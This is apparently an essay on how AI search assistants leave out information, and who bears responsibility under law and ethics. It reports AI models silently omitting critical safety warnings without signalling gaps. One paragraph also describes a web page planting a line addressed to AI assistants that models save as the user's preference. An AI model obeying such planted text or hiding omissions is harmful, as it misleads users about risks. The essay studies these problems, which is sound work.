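A list of search results shows some of the pages that were ranked low. The employee can see ten titles, notice that six belong to law firms, and scroll down. An assistant reads the pages for her and writes one answer, so she doesn't see the pages it rejected or what it left out of the pages it used.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the pages that AI search systems read with the pages they cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's models typically read ten relevant pages and cited five or fewer. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that its logs listed only the pages it had decided to cite. A reader who opened every link would still have missed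 much of what these systems had read. The figures don't measure how much useful information was lost, because an uncited page may have repeated the others. Strauss and colleagues recommend that every AI search service provide a standard record of the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited.

Comparing the answer with ordinary search results is a poor check because the two often come from different pages, as Chen and colleagues found. Even for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its own results, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the links were in the top ten ordinary results. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes research in which the sources also varied between repeats of the same query.

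The form of an answer can also hide a disagreement. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries made polarised discussions on social media look balanced. A one-sided question can instead produce a one-sided answer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 Deep Research answered "why should we ban bottled water?" with mostly one side of the debate. If the employee asks why her dismissal would be illegal, she may get a well-sourced list of reasons and never learn that it might be legal.

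What an assistant remembers about its user can also lead it to leave out information. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer should include a warning about carbon monoxide. With only neutral facts in memory, between 4% and 16% of answers lacked something critical, depending on the model. When the memory included a single line saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers", between 12% and 64% did. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no hint that anything was missing.

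A web page can plant such a preference. When an article contained one line addressed to AI assistants, two of the five models always saved that line as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then answered the generator question with "Under an eave or awning." The other three models saved the line less often or not at all, so developers can make this less likely.

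Cahyono also tried two remedies. Instructing the models to keep important information and admit to gaps reduced silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but the answers still left out most of the missing information. Four of the five models did better when they listed what the user must know before seeing her preferences, and then wrote the answer. A local assistant could do the same with each search, though it would reply more slowly.

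### Who could be responsible

At least five parties influence what a local assistant leaves out. Each could, in its own way, keep the employee from seeing the trade union's guide to dismissal.

| Party | What it decides | How it could keep the guide from her |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model has learned and what it refuses | The model prefers the confident style of sales pages |
| Device maker | Which assistants can run, and what they can reach | The phone closes the assistant before it has read enough pages |
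| Assistant's author | The default instructions, search service and settings | The assistant opens only the first five results |
| Index provider | Which pages are in the index, and in what order | The guide is in fortieth place |
| User | Her profile, filters and saved files | She has asked for nothing discouraging |

One company can fill several of these roles. Apple makes the phone, the assistant and some of the models, while a volunteer project may make only the assistant. It seems fair to hold each party responsible for what it decided and could have corrected. By that standard, the assistant's author is often the most responsible, because few users change the defaults and the author decides whether users can find out what is missing.

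The law does not yet follow this principle closely. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation only for injuries, damaged property and lost data. An employee who missed the deadline for challenging her dismissal would have suffered none of these. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business.

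### A defamatory page in a local index

Suppose a former colleague writes on a blog that the employee's manager stole from the pension fund. A court finds the accusation false and orders the colleague to remove the page, and search providers drop it from their indexes. But the employee's assistant had saved a copy in April, and when she asks about her manager in October, it repeats the accusation, which it should have left out.

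Defamation requires someone to pass a statement on to another person, so reading an old copy in private does not normally qualify. But if she forwards the answer to her colleagues, she publishes the accusation and could be liable for it. The index provider met its responsibility by removing the page, and the device maker has no practical way to know about it. The model developer would be involved only if the model had learned the accusation in training, in which case deleting the saved page would not be enough.

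The assistant's author could do more by having it show the date of the saved copy and check whether the page still exists before it repeats a serious accusation against a named person. But the check would reveal to the website, or anyone watching the connection, what the user was reading about, and pages disappear for many reasons unrelated to the accusation. A better method would be a public list of withdrawn pages that every device downloads in full, so that nobody learns which entry a particular user needed. The list could contain coded fingerprints instead of addresses, so that people couldn't simply read it to find libels.

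Deleting the page from every device would protect the manager better, but someone would need the power to delete files from private computers. In 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller did not own the rights. Amazon apologised, but a company with that power could also delete a true accusation. A warning beside the saved copy is therefore a better compromise, even though some users will ignore it.

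### A child's assistant set by a parent

A father sets up an assistant for his 14-year-old daughter and blocks pages about sex. He is responsible for that choice, and most people would accept his right to make it. But he doesn't know which pages the software will block under that rule. It may also hide a page about contraception or a helpline for victims of abuse. The assistant's developer decided what the category covers, and so should answer for those pages.

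It is harder to say what should happen if the father is the danger. A girl abused at home needs to find help that he may have deliberately blocked. An author can make emergency services and children's helplines impossible to block, and can tell the child that a filter is on. This overrides the owner's settings, which local assistants are supposed to avoid. However, the arguments for local control mostly depend on the owner also being the user, and here they are two people. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified, gives children a right to seek information and calls for parents' guidance to change as children mature.

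The same division exists on a work laptop. If a company configured an employee's assistant to avoid trade union websites, running it locally would give her no control over what it left out.

### An assistant told to hide opposing news

An adult tells her assistant to hide every news outlet that opposes her political party. She is as free to do this as to cancel a newspaper, and she is the one responsible for what she misses. The index provider and model developer have no duty to make her read the other side.

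Her responsibility is limited because she can't foresee every question her rule will affect. Months later, she asks when a new law on sick pay takes effect. Only a newspaper that her rule excludes has reported that the government postponed the law, so the assistant gives her the old date. Cahyono found the same problem with preferences for brevity, which users express once and models apply to questions nobody had in mind. The assistant's author could largely prevent this problem by having the assistant say that her rule removed four pages and offer to show them. If the assistant inferred the rule from her clicks, its author is responsible for much more, because she never chose the rule.

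A cloud provider that follows the same instruction for one user is in much the same position as the local assistant's author. Its position changes if it applies such a rule to everyone or sets it by default, because the rule then affects millions of people who did not ask for it. European law on large search providers mainly addresses the second case.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Besides its rules on data access and audits, the Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess at least once a year how the design of their services and algorithms could contribute to systemic risks, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content and harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security among these risks. Vermeulen and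 Lemoine add that the law names media pluralism as a separate risk. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

These companies must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. A user who chose it would still get ranked results, but her history would not affect the ranking. For ChatGPT, this could mean searching without the facts it has saved from earlier conversations. The rule's requirements are less clear when a model writes one answer instead of recommending several pages.

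*ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joins Google Search and Bing, which the Commission designated in 2023. ChatGPT's new duties include a public archive of its advertisements.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, because the law defines a search engine as a service for searching, "in principle, all websites". Many of ChatGPT's answers involve no search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. For now, it could matter legally whether ChatGPT left out the union's guide after searching the web or when answering from its training data alone.

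None of these duties apply to the employee's own assistant. The law regulates services that one party provides to others, and she is not providing a service by running a program for herself. Her assistant also has only one user, far below the law's threshold of 45 million, and a risk assessment about elections would make no sense for her laptop. The developer of an open-weight model supplies a file and usually doesn't know what people do with it. In hybrid search, a large index provider still has duties for the candidates it supplies, but not for how her laptop reorders them.

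This is right for one person's settings, since few people would want a regulator to assess what they choose to read. But the same reasoning could exempt a company whose local assistant had 60 million European users, all with the same default ranking and automatic updates. That company would influence as many people as a designated search engine does, without necessarily operating a search service. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting people who use an assistant's default settings, wherever the model runs, and leaving alone people who write their own.

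### Duties of loyalty

Reisman and Whitt want AI agents to have the duties that the law already places on people who act for others, such as lawyers and trustees: good faith, care and loyalty. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, has drafted three similar duties for browsers and other software that visits websites for a user, which hidde.blog summarises as protection, honesty and loyalty. If such a duty had legal force, a company that took money to leave the union's guide out of an answer would breach it, even if every sentence in the answer was true.

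The best objection is that the employee would seldom discover the omission. Even if she did, she would have to show that disloyalty caused it, and a model can drop a page for reasons that even its developer can't explain. If she had assembled the assistant herself, there might be no company to sue. Loyalty to her also doesn't help other people, such as the manager in the defamation case.

A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could require an assistant's author to tell users when a filter has removed pages and whose rule the filter applied. Anyone could test compliance by giving the assistant pages that its filter should remove and checking whether it reports the removal. The duty would not cover pages that the index never supplied, or a model's subtle preference for one kind of source.

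### Third-party filters

Middleware is software from an independent company or group that filters or reorders a platform's content for the user. Reisman and Whitt argue that people should be able to choose their own filter, a liberty they call "freedom of impression". Piccardi and colleagues showed with their extension that a filter can work on a major platform without the platform's cooperation. Lazar thinks language models make such filters more practical, because the models don't need the platforms' data on users' behaviour.

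But middleware, like hybrid search, can't restore what the platform withholds. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full collection. Their extension also sent each person's feed to a server, so users had to trust the filter's operator as well as X. A local model would remove the need to trust the operator, but it still couldn't restore posts that X withholds.

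### Credentials for agents

The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose would list an agent's model, tools and permitted actions, and would probably link the agent to a responsible person or company through an anonymised identifier. Users could then allow their agents to deal only with agents that carry these credentials. The credentials would also help a shop decide whether to trust an assistant placing an order, and help a harmed customer find out whom to complain to.

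It would help much less with omissions. An outsider can complain about something an agent does to them, but when an assistant fails to mention a page, only its user is affected, and she doesn't know. A credential could show that an independent tester had checked the assistant for silent filtering. Small projects might not be able to afford the test, though, and the credential would be weak evidence about an assistant whose owner had since rewritten its instructions.

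### Publicly funded models

Kapoor and colleagues call for governments to fund open models. Reisman and Whitt offer some support for this, as they see public AI as a useful addition to corporate AI, provided that different systems can work together. Developers of a public model would have no advertisers to please, and if they published the training data, researchers could look for the source of a slant.

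But a government may have its own reasons to leave things out. The post on hidde.blog borrows the writer Baldur Bjarnason's term "ideology dial" for something that whoever trains a model can turn. Public funding would give a government some influence over that dial, and ministers may care more than advertisers do about how an assistant describes a strike or an election. Independent management, like that of a public broadcaster, would reduce the risk, as would having several public models from different countries.

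### Stricter rules for platforms

Another approach is to regulate the large companies and leave local tools to people who want them. Kapoor and colleagues mention barring platforms from controlling agents in sensitive areas such as banking and healthcare, or requiring more transparency and outside audits, as the Digital Services Act does. The strongest argument for regulation is that it reaches more people. Most people use the assistant that comes with their phone or browser, so improving a popular service helps more of them than a better program that few will install.

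Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the United States will pass such laws. Even where they exist, the provider chooses what to show, and a regulator that looks for risks to society may not notice when an assistant leaves out a page that a single employee needed. A government that can tell a provider to reduce risks to public debate may be tempted to define those risks to suit itself. Local tools would then give users a useful alternative.

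The five proposals are compatible and have different weaknesses. Rules for large providers could protect most users soonest. A duty to disclose filtering is the most promising addition for local assistants, because it sets a specific requirement for the author and leaves users free to filter as they like.

### Private filters and public debate

All these proposals ask whether an assistant serves its user. Some critics worry more about everyone else. If each person's assistant selects the news by a private rule, citizens may no longer know the same facts or hear about the same events, and a false belief can last longer because the people who could correct it never reach those who hold it. (The studies of filter bubbles found that people's own choices narrow their reading more than Google's ranking does, so user-controlled filters could make this worse.)

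In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) give this worry a moral basis. They argue that people can owe one another attention, even when it changes nothing. A babysitter who stares at her phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps soundly. They think Americans likewise owed it to each other to pay attention to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Deciding what deserves attention is also a skill, which people learn by practice and may lose if software always decides for them. On this view, the woman who hides all opposing news fails her fellow citizens as well as herself.

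When one company selects the news for hundreds of millions of people, they share a debate, but a single slant or mistake reaches them all at once. Private filters would at least make different mistakes, unless they all used the same model and defaults. Reisman and Whitt argue that society was never a single audience, and that people have always learned what to believe partly through communities that disagree with one another. They consider central control of what everyone sees illegitimate.

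Filters can also improve a debate. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people whose feeds hid hostile political posts felt warmer towards their opponents afterwards, and missing those posts did not obviously make them worse citizens. Schuster and Lazar themselves think generative AI could support people's judgement about what deserves attention. Lazar would allow a filter to be "modestly paternalistic", for instance by including important news the user had not asked for, if it is open about doing so.

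For now, assistants probably have a limited effect on what the public discusses. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Most people still hear about major events from television, social media, friends and colleagues. The objection will be stronger if assistants replace those sources too.

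An assistant's filter is unlikely to keep news of an election from an employee, but it could easily keep out a less prominent subject, such as a public consultation on sick pay, which few outlets cover and which she would want to answer. An assistant could show a few items of public importance each week regardless of its user's profile. Somebody would have to choose those items, so the user should be able to see who does and pick someone else.
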